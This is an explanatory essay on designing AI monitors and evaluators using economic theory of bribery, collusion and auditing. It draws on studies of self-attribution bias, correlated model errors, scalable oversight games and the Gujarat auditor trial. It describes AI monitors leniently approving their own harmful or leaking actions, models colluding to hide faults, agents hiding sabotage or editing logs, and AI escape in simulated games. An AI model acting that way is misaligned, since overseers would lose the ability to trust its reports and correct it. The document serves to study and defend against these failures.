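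Extortion weakens deterrence because innocent people may have to pay too. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an offender has an 11% chance of being caught and fined $10,000, so an offence costs $1,100 on average. With corrupt enforcers, the offender pays a $7,000 bribe instead, which lowers the average cost to $770. Innocent people also face a 3.3% chance of having to pay $7,000, or $231 on average. Committing the offence therefore costs only $539 more than staying innocent, less than half the original $1,100. Fining extortion doesn't help in their model, because enforcers who can't extort money will frame people for the reward instead.

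Economists disagree about whether a principal should tolerate bribery or extortion. Polinsky and Shavell find that it may be best to stop bribery and accept some extortion. *Bribery versus extortion* (Khalil, Lawarree and Yun, 2010) finds that a principal should sometimes tolerate bribery but never extortion, because a bribe at least penalises bad behaviour, whereas extortion punishes people who did the right thing. Polinsky and Shavell assume that incorruptible outsiders can investigate and impose fines, while Khalil and colleagues assume there are no such outsiders.

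The type of evidence also matters. In the 2008 draft *Bribery vs. extortion*, a supervisor can't forge evidence alone but can do so with the agent's help, just as a police officer and a drunk driver could swap a blood sample. To stop them from forging proof of good work, the principal has to pay the supervisor for reporting that she found nothing conclusive. But she can then threaten to suppress an honest agent's real proof of good work, because she is also paid for an inconclusive report. A company that pays auditors for "inconclusive" verdicts could face the same problem.

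This is a strong argument for rewarding monitors for evidence that the principal can check. A monitor might have to submit a test that the code fails, for example, and the principal might expose 90% of fabricated reports by running the tests. In the example above, the monitor would then gain from fabrication only if the reward exceeded 900, so the principal could safely offer the 80 that prevents bribery. Offering 80 for a vague warning that some code "looks suspicious" would mostly produce more warnings.

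### Leniency without a deal

A monitor might approve a harmful change written by a copy of itself for several reasons. It may have chosen to protect the copy, it may be lenient towards anything that resembles its own earlier output, or it may have failed to recognise the fault. These causes lead to the same verdict but call for different responses.

| Cause | Typical sign | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
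| Deliberate collusion | Verdicts change with what the evaluator or the actor stands to gain | Change the rewards and limit contact |
| Favour towards its own work | Verdicts change when the same work appears in a fresh conversation | Use a fresh conversation or another model |
| Shared blind spot | Verdicts don't depend on rewards or context, and similar models make the same mistake | Add tests, people or a model that makes different mistakes |

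The sign of deliberate collusion is the least reliable, because a colluding model that suspects it is being tested could behave well until the test ends.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied how leniently models judge their own work. It reports results for ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though it lists eleven. Each model judged the same action in different positions. In the baseline, the action appeared in a new conversation as the user's submission. In the *previous-turn* condition, it appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the *same-turn* condition, the model produced the action and rated it within one response.

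In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated their correctness. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that there would be enough wrong patches, and used the benchmark's own tests to determine which patches worked. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one (counting ties as half), was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. Ratings rose more for failing patches, the ones a monitor most needs to catch, than for working ones.

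The researchers also added misleading code comments that called for insecure changes, a form of *prompt injection*, and kept only the patches that followed those comments. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the monitor's own work. In another test, a model handling company emails could leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of real leaks as 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but as 0 when the leaks were its own. Opposite reversals were 5 to 10 times rarer.

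Telling a model who wrote the patch made little difference to its ratings. When Khullar and colleagues kept the baseline format and attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to no one, each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. The leniency appeared when the conversation itself implied that the model had written the patch. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently reduce it.

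Tests with stored examples mostly hid the problem. When a model rated patches that another model had written, AUROC was 0.99 even if the patches were presented as its own earlier messages. A developer that tested its monitor this way would overestimate the monitor's accuracy and might choose the wrong threshold for flagging. The main comparison is imperfect because the paper's figure shows GPT-5 rating its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's, so differences between the two judges could also affect the ratings. But the researchers also tested many other pairs of models, and the inflated ratings were concentrated where the judge and the author were the same model.

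The bias wasn't universal. It sometimes appeared with stored examples too, particularly in scenarios about scam emails and suspicious pop-ups. Khullar and colleagues say that when models rated stored essays for harmfulness, lenient shifts were more common than harsh ones, but their ranking shows seven of the ten models becoming harsher on average, by up to 2.4 points. The tasks were also short, so the results don't show how strong the bias would be after an agent had worked for hours and had a long history of decisions to defend.

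A developer can easily avoid this failure by copying the action and the relevant history into a fresh conversation and asking for a verdict there. Developers may be tempted to ask a follow-up question in the original conversation instead, partly to save money, because the model can then reuse calculations it has already made. A developer that does this should test the monitor on work the monitor has just produced, not only on a stored file.

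Other studies have examined *self-preference*, a model's tendency to choose its own output over someone else's. Khullar and colleagues cite work by Panickssery and others which found that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and linked this ability to favouring it. Wataoka and others traced the effect to familiarity, since models give higher scores to text they find predictable. Self-preference is harder to interpret than self-attribution bias, because a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. It is also harder to fix, because a model's writing stays just as familiar in a fresh conversation. Khullar and colleagues also cite work which found that models prefer the output of related models, so another model from the same family may not be neutral either.

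### Mistakes that models share

A principal can try to avoid both problems by adding a second monitor from another company, but this helps less if the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each monitor misses 20% of harmful transcripts. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 4%. If the second monitor misses 60% of the transcripts the first one missed, both miss 12%, so adding it reduces the miss rate by 8 percentage points instead of 16.

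*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used two public leaderboards with multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Counting agreement on all questions would be misleading, because two accurate models agree on most of them just by being right. With four options, two models that picked at random among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. The paper found that errors were substantially correlated, and more so among more accurate models.

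The 87% rate of shared wrong answers on the Colombian law benchmark could be partly due to questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which people might also choose. If so, the shared errors are no less harmful to a principal, and a human reviewer may miss them too.

Neither result directly measures how often two monitors would miss the same sabotage. When the only verdicts are "pass" and "flag", two monitors that are both wrong always give the same answer, so their rate of agreement when both are wrong would be 100% for any pair. The principal needs to know how often the second monitor misses harmful cases that the first one missed. It can estimate this from planted cases, but it needs many of them. If the first monitor misses 20%, then 100 planted harmful cases yield only about 20 on which to judge the second.

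The link with accuracy is also a problem for a company that upgrades its monitors. Suppose the new models each miss 10% of harmful transcripts instead of 20%, but the second now misses 80% of what the first missed. The share that both miss falls from 12% to 8%, but the second monitor prevents only 2 misses per 100 harmful transcripts, down from 8. The company might then gain more from a reviewer with different information, such as one that runs the code, than from another model that reads the same text.

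Larger rewards can't correct a mistake that the evaluator doesn't know it is making, and rewards for agreement can even reinforce it.

### Whether models protect each other

A model might also go easy on another model to save it from a bad mark or from shutdown. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work that raises the possibility that a monitor would not report a harmful action if it inferred that a copy of itself had taken it. They think this is unlikely to explain their own results, because the models they tested are very unlikely to be scheming. But a monitor that excuses its own actions does similar damage whether it does so out of habit or on purpose. Khullar and colleagues conclude that a developer can't rule out collusion-like failures by ruling out scheming, and that finding such a failure isn't decisive evidence of scheming.

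Telling models that they had written the insecure patch did not substantially lower the risk rating they gave it. This is evidence against the simplest form of loyalty, in which a model protects anything labelled as its own work. However, nothing in that test suggested that a bad rating would harm the author, so a model that cared about another model's survival would have had no reason to act.

A convincing test of whether an AI judge is loyal to other models would keep the work the same and vary the consequences of the mark. For example, the judge could be told either that a low mark will get the model that wrote the work shut down or that it will have no effect. Higher marks in the shutdown condition would show that consequences influence the verdict, but would not establish loyalty. The judge might be just as reluctant to get a human author fired, or it might be following what it takes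 to be the story in the prompt. The experiment would also need human authors with something comparable to lose, and a version that mentions the consequences only as an incidental detail. The judge's instructions matter too, because weighing the author's interests is a failure if the judge was told to consider only the work, but not if it was told to weigh them.

Actors can also coordinate with each other. In August 2026, METR reported that AI agents that were supposed to be isolated in a security evaluation had communicated and worked together without permission. This suggests that a principal shouldn't assume its models are isolated just because it intended them to be, though it doesn't show that monitors would join in such coordination.

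### Making collusion harder

The most direct remedy is to reward acting and reporting separately, so that an honest report doesn't reduce the reward for the work. In Tirole's terms, the actor then gains nothing from silence. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a single model. After answering, the model writes a *confession*, an account of whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer. In tests on a version of GPT-5, the model often confessed when its answers were dishonest or incomplete, and training made its confessions modestly more honest.

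Confessions have two weaknesses. Someone has to judge whether they are honest, and that judge can be wrong in the same ways as any other. The model also writes its confession right after its own answer, and Khullar and colleagues found that models are most lenient in that position. The separation has to continue after training. If a company withdraws every agent that admits a fault, an agent that cares about staying in use will again gain from hiding its faults. It would make more sense to fix admitted faults and reserve the harsher response for concealed ones.

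Using a *different model family* for the evaluator is better supported by evidence, though only for some problems. Khullar and colleagues' tests across pairs of models suggest that either a different family or a fresh conversation removes most of the self-attribution bias in code review, and a fresh conversation costs less. The results on correlated errors suggest that a different family helps less with blind spots. Its main advantage against deliberate collusion is that two models with different weights are less likely to share a goal or recognise each other's habits. This argument is plausible but hard to test without models that actually collude.

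Principals can also *assign evaluators at random* and avoid pairing the same evaluator and actor repeatedly. Tirole argues in a working paper that secret deals depend on long relationships because no court will enforce them. He uses this argument to explain the rotation of managers, the use of outside consultants and anonymous review at academic journals. Suppose an actor asks an evaluator to hide a fault and promises a favour worth 10 the next time they meet. If they always work together, the promise is worth 10. If the principal picks one of 20 evaluators at random each time, the chance that they meet on the next case is 5%, so the promise is worth 0.5 for that case, which is less than a reward of 1 for reporting the fault.

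Rotation does not seem to have been tested on language models as a defence against collusion, and Tirole describes his evidence from human organisations as casual. Rotation probably matters most for audit firms, whose dependence on repeat business is a separate problem. A frozen model with no memory between cases can't wait for a favour to be returned. But if ten of the 20 evaluators are copies of one model, and each treats a favour to any copy as a favour to itself, the promise is worth 5 again. Copies could also follow the same lenient rule without any promise. The principal should therefore rotate between different models, not just copies, and control what the evaluators can send each other.

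*Rewards for the first to report* give colluding evaluators a reason to report one another. Competition authorities similarly offer leniency to the first cartel member that confesses. Suppose two evaluators have agreed to hide a fault, and each gains 10 if both stay silent. If one reports, it gets immunity and the other loses 40. An evaluator that thinks its partner will report with probability t expects 10 × (1 − t) − 40 × t from staying silent. This is negative when t is above 20%, so reporting first and getting immunity is better. If the principal adds a reward of 5 for the first report, the threshold falls to 10%. The principal doesn't have to detect the collusion itself, as long as each evaluator has some reason to doubt the other.

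Two copies of a model may have little reason to doubt each other, since each can expect the other to decide as it does. Leniency for agents that report collusion is therefore likely to work least well against the pairs that collude most easily. It also gives agents a new reason to fabricate reports, because a false accusation could earn the reward and remove a competitor. As with other rewards for reports, the principal would need evidence it can check. This method, too, seems untested on language models.

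Finally, the principal can give the evaluator a *fixed amount of reward to distribute*. Tirole suggests that this is why firms often let supervisors choose whom to promote but not how many people to promote. Similarly, a judge that has to rank eight attempts can't reward them all highly. Developers already train models on rankings for other reasons, so this would be easy to adopt, but a judge can still favour one author over another. The ranking also doesn't show whether any attempt is safe to use if all eight come from the same actor and contain the same hidden fault.

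## Who checks the evaluator

A principal that rotates its evaluators or plants test cases still relies on somebody to do this honestly. If a company needs a monitor because it can't trust its coding agent, it may also need a second monitor to check the first, and a third to check the second. However long the chain is, nobody checks the last evaluator. It may stop checking, which removes the previous evaluator's reason to check, and so on down to the first monitor.

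Hurwicz shared the Nobel prize in economics for mechanism design. His prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), traces the problem to the Roman author Juvenal, who suggested that a husband can't keep his wife faithful by hiring guards because he can't trust the guards either. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz takes a position between the two. He argues that nobody has an infinite supply of guards, but societies enforce many rules reasonably well, so the chain of guards watching guards must end somewhere.

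### A small trusted check at the top

The simplest way to end it is to put people the principal trusts at the top and ration their time by sampling. Suppose a monitor reads a million actions by a coding agent. A second model rechecks a random 1% of the monitor's verdicts, and people recheck a random 1% of the second model's reports. That makes 10,000 reports and 100 human checks. If a share f of the second model's reports is false, the chance that people see at least one false report is

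1 − (1 − f)^100.

The chance that 100 human checks catch at least one false report is 87% if 2% of the reports are false, but only 18% if 0.2% are. A hundred checks can therefore reveal widespread carelessness in a system that handles a million actions, but they will probably miss a low rate of error. If all 100 checks turn up nothing, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of the reports are false, which still allows for nearly 300 false reports. These figures assume that people recognise every false report they read. If they recognise only half, the 87% and 18% chances fall to 63% and 10%.

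A second model that does no work could easily pass this test. Suppose 0.2% of the monitor's verdicts are wrong. If the second model endorses every verdict without reading it, 0.2% of its own reports will be wrong too, and there is an 82% chance that the people at the top will notice nothing. The chance that a false verdict is properly checked then falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, so by the stake formula, the penalty needed to deter one rises from 100 times the monitor's gain to 10,000 times. Planted cases would expose the second model much faster, since it would endorse every false verdict the company slipped into its queue.

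Random sampling is worst at finding rare, severe failures. Suppose the monitor misses 20 catastrophic actions in the million. The chance that the second model rechecks at least one of them is 18%, and the chance that a person does is 0.2%. The company would do better to check the actions that could do the most damage. If it can identify 1,000 such actions, and all 20 misses are among them, the second model can recheck all 1,000 and people can read 100 of those reports. The chance that a person sees at least one of the misses then rises to about 88%, still with only 100 human checks.

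But this leaves nobody to check the second model's ordinary work. If the company instead splits the human checks evenly, it has just under a two-thirds chance of seeing a catastrophic miss, and about the same chance of noticing a 2% error rate elsewhere. The company also has to know in advance which actions are dangerous. An agent that hides sabotage in an action that looks harmless would escape the targeted checks and probably the random ones too. If a single failure would be intolerable, finding it in a sample the next day is too late, so the company has to limit what the agent can do.

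### Guards in a circle

Hurwicz first lists physical devices that can end the regress because they need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. A computing environment that holds no passwords to the live system works similarly. He also lists people he calls *intervenors*, who are more important than the devices. Their own standards rule out corruption, and they have enough power to discourage it in others. He thinks such people are rare but do exist, and that well-functioning societies try to choose them as judges and rulers.

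The regress can also end with people who have an interest in good enforcement. Voters who suffer from corrupt policing can remove the officials who supervise the police, which gives those officials a reason to do their job. In another of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting that led to arrests. These officials were unelected, but many wanted higher office, and the arrests helped their careers. Both cases depend on somebody outside the arrangement who gains from exposing it and has the power to do so. A software company's customers may have that interest and some of that power, but they seldom see the evidence.

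The chain can also form a loop. In Hurwicz's example, guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, so every guard has a watcher and no fourth guard is needed. Hurwicz adds the condition that watching must make the other guard truthful.

Suppose three guards of a treasure are arranged in a circle, each watched by another. A guard loses 1 by watching, and loses 5 if it neglects to watch and its own watcher notices. Watching is then worthwhile for a guard who thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its watcher is paying attention. No guard gains by stopping if the others are all watching, or by starting if none of them are, so the circle can be stable with nobody guarding the treasure.

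One guard that always watches is enough to prevent this. If guard 2 always watches, guard 1 has to watch as well, which forces guard 3 to watch. But one incompetent guard can leave the treasure unguarded even if the other two are capable. If guard 3 can't tell whether guard 2 is watching, guard 2 has no reason to watch, and then neither does guard 1. A circle of AI monitors would therefore need at least one member that checks regardless of its incentives, and none that is easy to fool. Three copies of one model would be a poor choice because they share the same blind spots.

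More generally, an arrangement that is stable on paper can still fail if someone breaks its rules. Economists sometimes say that an equilibrium enforces itself because nobody gains by departing from it, but Hurwicz objects that this considers only the moves that the rules allow. He calls the game with all possible moves, legal and illegal, the *true game*. In the circle, a guard can only watch or not watch, but a monitor with access to the logs might be able to edit them. The principal has to check that honesty is the best strategy in the true game, which is harder because the principal must first think of the illegal moves.

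Azrieli's *Monitoring experts* finds the cheapest contract that gets experts to collect information and report it honestly when their pay can depend only on what they all report, as in peer prediction.

### Paying the monitor to find ordered violations

A principal can check a monitor without hiring a second one if it already knows what the monitor should find. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010 working paper; final version 2012) starts with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, Bob will give whichever report earns the bonus without counting. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but also no reason to count. Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. She pays Bob on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only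 if he doesn't. Bob now has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

Rahman extends this to a worker and a monitor. In the coding example, the company would secretly tell its agent to break a rule, such as skipping a required test, in a share q of its tasks. The monitor doesn't know which tasks these are. If reading a transcript costs the monitor 1, the company pays it

- 1 / (1 − q) for reporting that the agent followed the rules when the company told it to follow them
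- 1 / q for reporting a violation when the company ordered one
- nothing if the report doesn't match the order

With q = 2%, these payments are 1.02 and 50. A monitor that reads everything earns 2 on average and spends 1, so it keeps 1. A monitor that always reports "followed the rules" without reading also keeps 1 on average, as does one that always reports a violation. Raising both payments makes reading strictly better. The 50 equals the penalty in the planted-case formula for a perfectly reliable checker, though here it is a reward.

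The monitor's purpose is to find violations that nobody ordered. This contract pays nothing for those, but the monitor still has reason to report them because it can't tell them apart from ordered ones. If the agent breaks the rule on its own in another 2% of tasks, half of the violations the monitor sees are ordered. Reporting a violation then earns 25 on average, and keeping quiet earns about 0.51. The monitor should therefore report every violation, and the company can investigate the ones it didn't order.

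Covert tests like this are common outside AI. Rahman describes US government investigators who smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test border patrols. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in with all the money.

Rahman's more general result addresses the regress in which the principal has to rule out every shortcut a monitor could take, then every shortcut within that shortcut, and so on. The principal only has to deter shortcuts that change the pattern of the monitor's reports, and it can detect those with a contract like Bob's. Any other shortcut is *undetectable*, meaning that the reports would follow the same pattern as careful monitoring whatever anybody else did. An undetectable shortcut catches the worker's violations as well as careful monitoring does, so the principal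 has no need to prevent it. The regress ends when the monitor has a finite number of options. For an AI monitor, the difficulty is the condition that the reports match whatever anybody else does. A monitor that skims may match a careful one on every violation the company has thought to order and still miss a kind of sabotage that the company never thought of.

The contract works only under several conditions:

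- *The agent must not reveal its orders.* If it tells the monitor that it received an order to work, both can do nothing and still collect their pay. Rahman points out that keeping the secret remains an equilibrium, but so far as the two can communicate, they both gain by sharing it.
- *The worker must not be the one giving the orders.* A principal who was also the worker would be tempted to ignore its own secret order, so that the monitor's correct report no longer matched it and the monitor earned nothing. A developer that tests an outside auditor with violations in its own product is in this position. An independent party should record the orders before the auditor reports.
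- *The company must be able to afford the payments.* If it orders violations in only 0.1% of tasks, each correct catch has to earn at least 1,000.
- *The violations must not do too much harm.* Rahman suggests replacing them with something costless, such as asking the worker to change the colour of his socks. An agent could similarly use an odd variable name. This would show that the monitor had read the code, but not that it could recognise sabotage.

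### Limiting what the monitor can do

A principal that can't make its monitor trustworthy can still choose how much power to give it. Bergemann and colleagues compare three levels of power in a simple model. Suppose an agent decides how much server capacity a company should add. The right amount, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent will learn it. An agent with bias b prefers θ + b. The monitor can't work out θ, but it can see the agent's bias, perhaps by reading the agent's reasoning. The monitor also has a bias, w, so it prefers θ + w. The company's loss is the square of the difference between the amount added and θ.

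The company can let the monitor do one of three things:

- *Approve or reject.* If the monitor approves, the agent chooses freely. If it rejects, the company adds a fixed 0.5.
- *Restrict actions.* The monitor decides which amounts the agent may choose, for example by setting a cap.
- *Set rewards.* The monitor decides how much reward the agent gets for each amount, and can therefore steer it to exactly θ + w.

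Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1, and the agent's bias is 0.3 with probability p and otherwise zero. The table shows the company's average loss, multiplied by 1,000.

| Monitor's power | Unbiased agent | Biased agent | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve or reject | 0 | 90 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Restrict actions | 2.7 | 63.3 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 14.8 |
| Set rewards | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

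Approval is best for the company when p is below about 0.09, restriction is best from there up to about 0.12, and reward-setting is best above that. A monitor that sets rewards replaces the agent's bias with its own, and the company loses 10 whichever agent it has, so reward-setting is worthwhile only if the agent is likely enough to be biased. The monitor never loses from having more power, so its opinion about how much power it should have is of little use to the company.

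The top row is less favourable to monitoring than it looks, because in this example the monitor approves both the biased and the unbiased agent, and the company would do just as well without it. The company would lose 83 if the biased agent were rejected, slightly less than the 90 it loses if the agent chooses freely. But the monitor shares a third of the agent's bias, so by its own standard it loses 40 by approving and 93 by rejecting. The result for small p is therefore really that the company should leave the agent alone.

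The monitor's restrictions also reflect its own preferences. It caps the biased agent at 0.9, which helps the company. But it makes the unbiased agent add at least 0.2, because it prefers slightly more capacity than that agent would choose.

A more biased monitor should have less power. If p stays at 5%, reward-setting is best for the company when the monitor's bias is below about 0.06, restriction is best up to about 0.08, and approval is best above that. The gains from choosing correctly are small near these boundaries and large further away. If p is 1%, for instance, the company loses 11 times as much when the monitor sets rewards as it does under approval.

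However, the company needs to know the monitor's bias to make this choice, so somebody has to measure it. Limiting the monitor's power reduces the harm it can do if nobody checks it, but it still needs to be checked.

### A menu that makes honesty best

Bergemann and colleagues also describe a scheme that works even if the company knows only an upper limit on the size of the monitor's bias. The monitor's only power is to report the agent's bias. Each possible report, b̂, selects one reward schedule from a menu the company wrote in advance.

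The main part of each schedule charges the agent 2 × b̂ for every unit of capacity, where b̂ is the bias the monitor reports. An agent with bias b then behaves as if its bias were b − b̂. If the agent's bias is 0.3 and the monitor reports 0.3, the charge is 0.6 per unit and the agent chooses exactly θ, which is what the company wants. But a monitor with a bias of 0.1 would prefer to report 0.2, because the agent would then act with a bias of 0.1 and choose the capacity the monitor wants.

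To deter such a report, the menu includes two extreme actions, such as adding 1.8 units of capacity or removing 0.8, alongside every amount from 0 to 1. The company sets the rewards so that the agent takes the high extreme when its remaining bias pushes its preferred amount above 1, and the low extreme when it pushes that amount below 0. An honest report leaves no remaining bias, so the agent takes neither extreme. If the monitor reports 0.2 instead of 0.3, the agent adds 1.8 units whenever the right amount is above 0.9, which happens 10% of the time. The monitor's average loss then rises from 10 to 56 (again multiplied by 1,000), so the monitor does better by reporting honestly.

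The extremes have to be far enough out to deter the most biased monitor that the company considers possible. If w̄ is the limit on the monitor's bias, the high extreme has to exceed

1 + w̄ + √(w̄² + 2w̄).

This is about 1.56 for a limit of 0.1 and about 2.62 for a limit of 0.5. The menu then makes honesty the monitor's only best choice for every bias within the limit, and the company always gets the action it wants.

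This result is elegant, but it requires the monitor to know the agent's bias, and even small errors cause large losses. Suppose an honest monitor estimates the bias as 0.28 when it is 0.3. The agent will take the high extreme 2% of the time, and the company will lose about 13.5, more than the 10 it would lose by letting the biased monitor set the rewards freely. If the monitor reports 0.2, whether by mistake or to do harm, the company loses about 81, almost as much as if it ignored the agent and always added 0.5.

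The threat also works only if the agent can take the extreme action and responds to the rewards as the theory predicts, and if the monitor dislikes the result. A monitor whose bias is outside the assumed limit might welcome it. For server capacity, the worst case is a large bill, which a company might accept to keep its monitor honest. For an agent with access to customer records, few companies would want to write a menu under which a false report leads to a disaster. The scheme therefore seems best suited to decisions where even the extreme actions are tolerable, and those are the decisions where an honest monitor matters least. Bergemann and colleagues call their paper preliminary, and it contains no experiments on this scheme.

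### Overseers of increasing strength

The methods above assume the evaluator's abilities are fixed. If the actor is much more capable than any evaluator the principal trusts, the principal could try to build up to a strong enough evaluator in steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks an even stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this *nested scalable oversight* and estimates how often it would succeed.

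*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* tests language models in four games in which a *guard* tries to stop an opponent called *Houdini* from evading oversight. It measures general ability by Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below its opponent is expected to win about 9% of the time. For each game, the paper estimates how skill in each role rises with general ability. It then calculates the chance of overseeing a model 400 points stronger than the first guard through a series of steps, in which each overseen model becomes the guard for a stronger one, using the number of steps that gives the highest chance of success.

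| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a secret killer through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault inserted into a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is only a slight exception, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. All the rates fall further as the gap grows.

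Stacking overseers helps when the task favours the overseer at equal ability. Otherwise it adds more chances to fail, because every step has to succeed. Suppose a guard beats an equally capable Houdini ten times out of eleven, and ability translates directly into skill at the game. If the target is 800 points stronger than the first guard, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, and all four succeed 33% of the time. But if the guard has no built-in advantage and the gap is 400 points, one step succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps both succeed only 6% of the time.

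Engels and colleagues therefore recommend oversight tasks that favour the guard and in which ability helps the guard more than its opponent. Ability helped the guard more in Mafia, debate and Wargames, but not in Backdoor Code, where more capable models were better at planting backdoors and hardly better at detecting them. This is less alarming than it sounds, because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

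These percentages are rough. The researchers told the models to misbehave, and acting out an escape on request is quite different from actually attempting one. They also ran only single-step games and calculated the multi-step results by assuming that steps are independent. If the same trick fools every guard in the chain, the real rates could be quite different.

A larger problem is that beating a model in a game doesn't make that model a trustworthy overseer. The calculation treats a model that loses to its guard as safe to use as the next guard. But catching a model's backdoor shows that the model can't be trusted with code. Somebody still has to correct the model and verify the correction, which none of the games tests. The guards were also trying to do their job, as instructed, so the success rates don't account for carelessness or collusion.

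The process would also have to work repeatedly as developers build new models. If each round of oversight had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of seven rounds without a failure would be about 48%. That example assumes a 90% chance of success per round, whereas the estimated chance of success at a 400-point gap is roughly 10% in three of the four games.

### Models that judge judges

A principal can also use one evaluator to check another, without making either one stronger. A *meta-judge* is a model that evaluates another judge's verdict instead of the original work. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys research on this method. A meta-judge typically reads the question, the answer, and the judge's score and reasons. It may discard unreliable verdicts, choose the best of several, or write a new one.

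Some of the results are encouraging. In one experiment, several models scored each verdict and the system kept only those that scored above a threshold. Precision rose by more than 15% on a benchmark of difficult comparisons, though the test used only 350 verdicts. Other researchers found that larger and more varied groups of judges were less affected by the order of the answers. But adding a judge unaffected by the order made little difference unless the meta-judge could identify that judge and give it more weight.

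Another method in the survey, *Meta-Rewarding*, uses one model as actor, judge and meta-judge. The model writes several answers, judges them, and then judges its own judgments. Training reinforces the answers and judgments the model rated higher. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way raised its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 22.9% to 39.4%. However, the benchmark also uses a language model as its judge, so the new score may partly measure how well the model learned to write answers that such judges rate highly.

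The judging improved less than the answers did. The gains shrank in later rounds, and the meta-judge kept favouring verdicts in certain positions despite attempts to correct this. The judge also gave high scores so often that it could barely separate good answers from better ones, and it improved little at evaluating answers that the model hadn't written itself. One would expect this when the same model fills every role, because nothing outside the model penalises a generous score.

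Silva and colleagues call meta-judging promising but conclude that stacking several layers of models has limited value. The models have similar biases, and a meta-judge mostly checks whether a verdict is consistent, not whether it is true. If a judge writes that a code change skips a required test and then gives it 9 out of 10, a meta-judge can detect the contradiction. But if the judge wrongly treats a library function as safe and reasons correctly from there, a meta-judge that makes the same error will approve the verdict, and a third layer probably would too.

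A company that stacks judges should therefore use some of its 100 human checks on verdicts that every layer agreed with, not only on disputed ones.

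## Paying human reviewers and outside auditors

The people who do those human checks and the outside firms that audit AI developers both need a reason to work carefully. The best evidence on how much their contracts matter comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to file a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant originally chose its own auditor and paid it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

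- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

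Under the old rules, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. They reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for fine particles from boiler chimneys, with 73% just below it. When the independent engineers measured the same pollutant, 59% of their readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings.

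The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the four economists' own research network, J-PAL, describes this as a 28% fall in air and water pollutants. But the fall in air pollution was small enough to be chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also influence the overall estimate, which nearly halves when the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the improvement came mostly from the dirtiest plants.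 An honest audit threatened those plants most, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. Without repeat checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still be valuable even with some checks. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory costs still has a reason to make up the numbers.

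The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, though something else could have changed at the same time. Unlike a bounty or vigilant pay, the bonus rewarded accurate readings whether the plant was clean or dirty. But its formula averaged overstatements and understatements together, so an auditor could offset one false reading with another.

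Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor the regulator can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed price.

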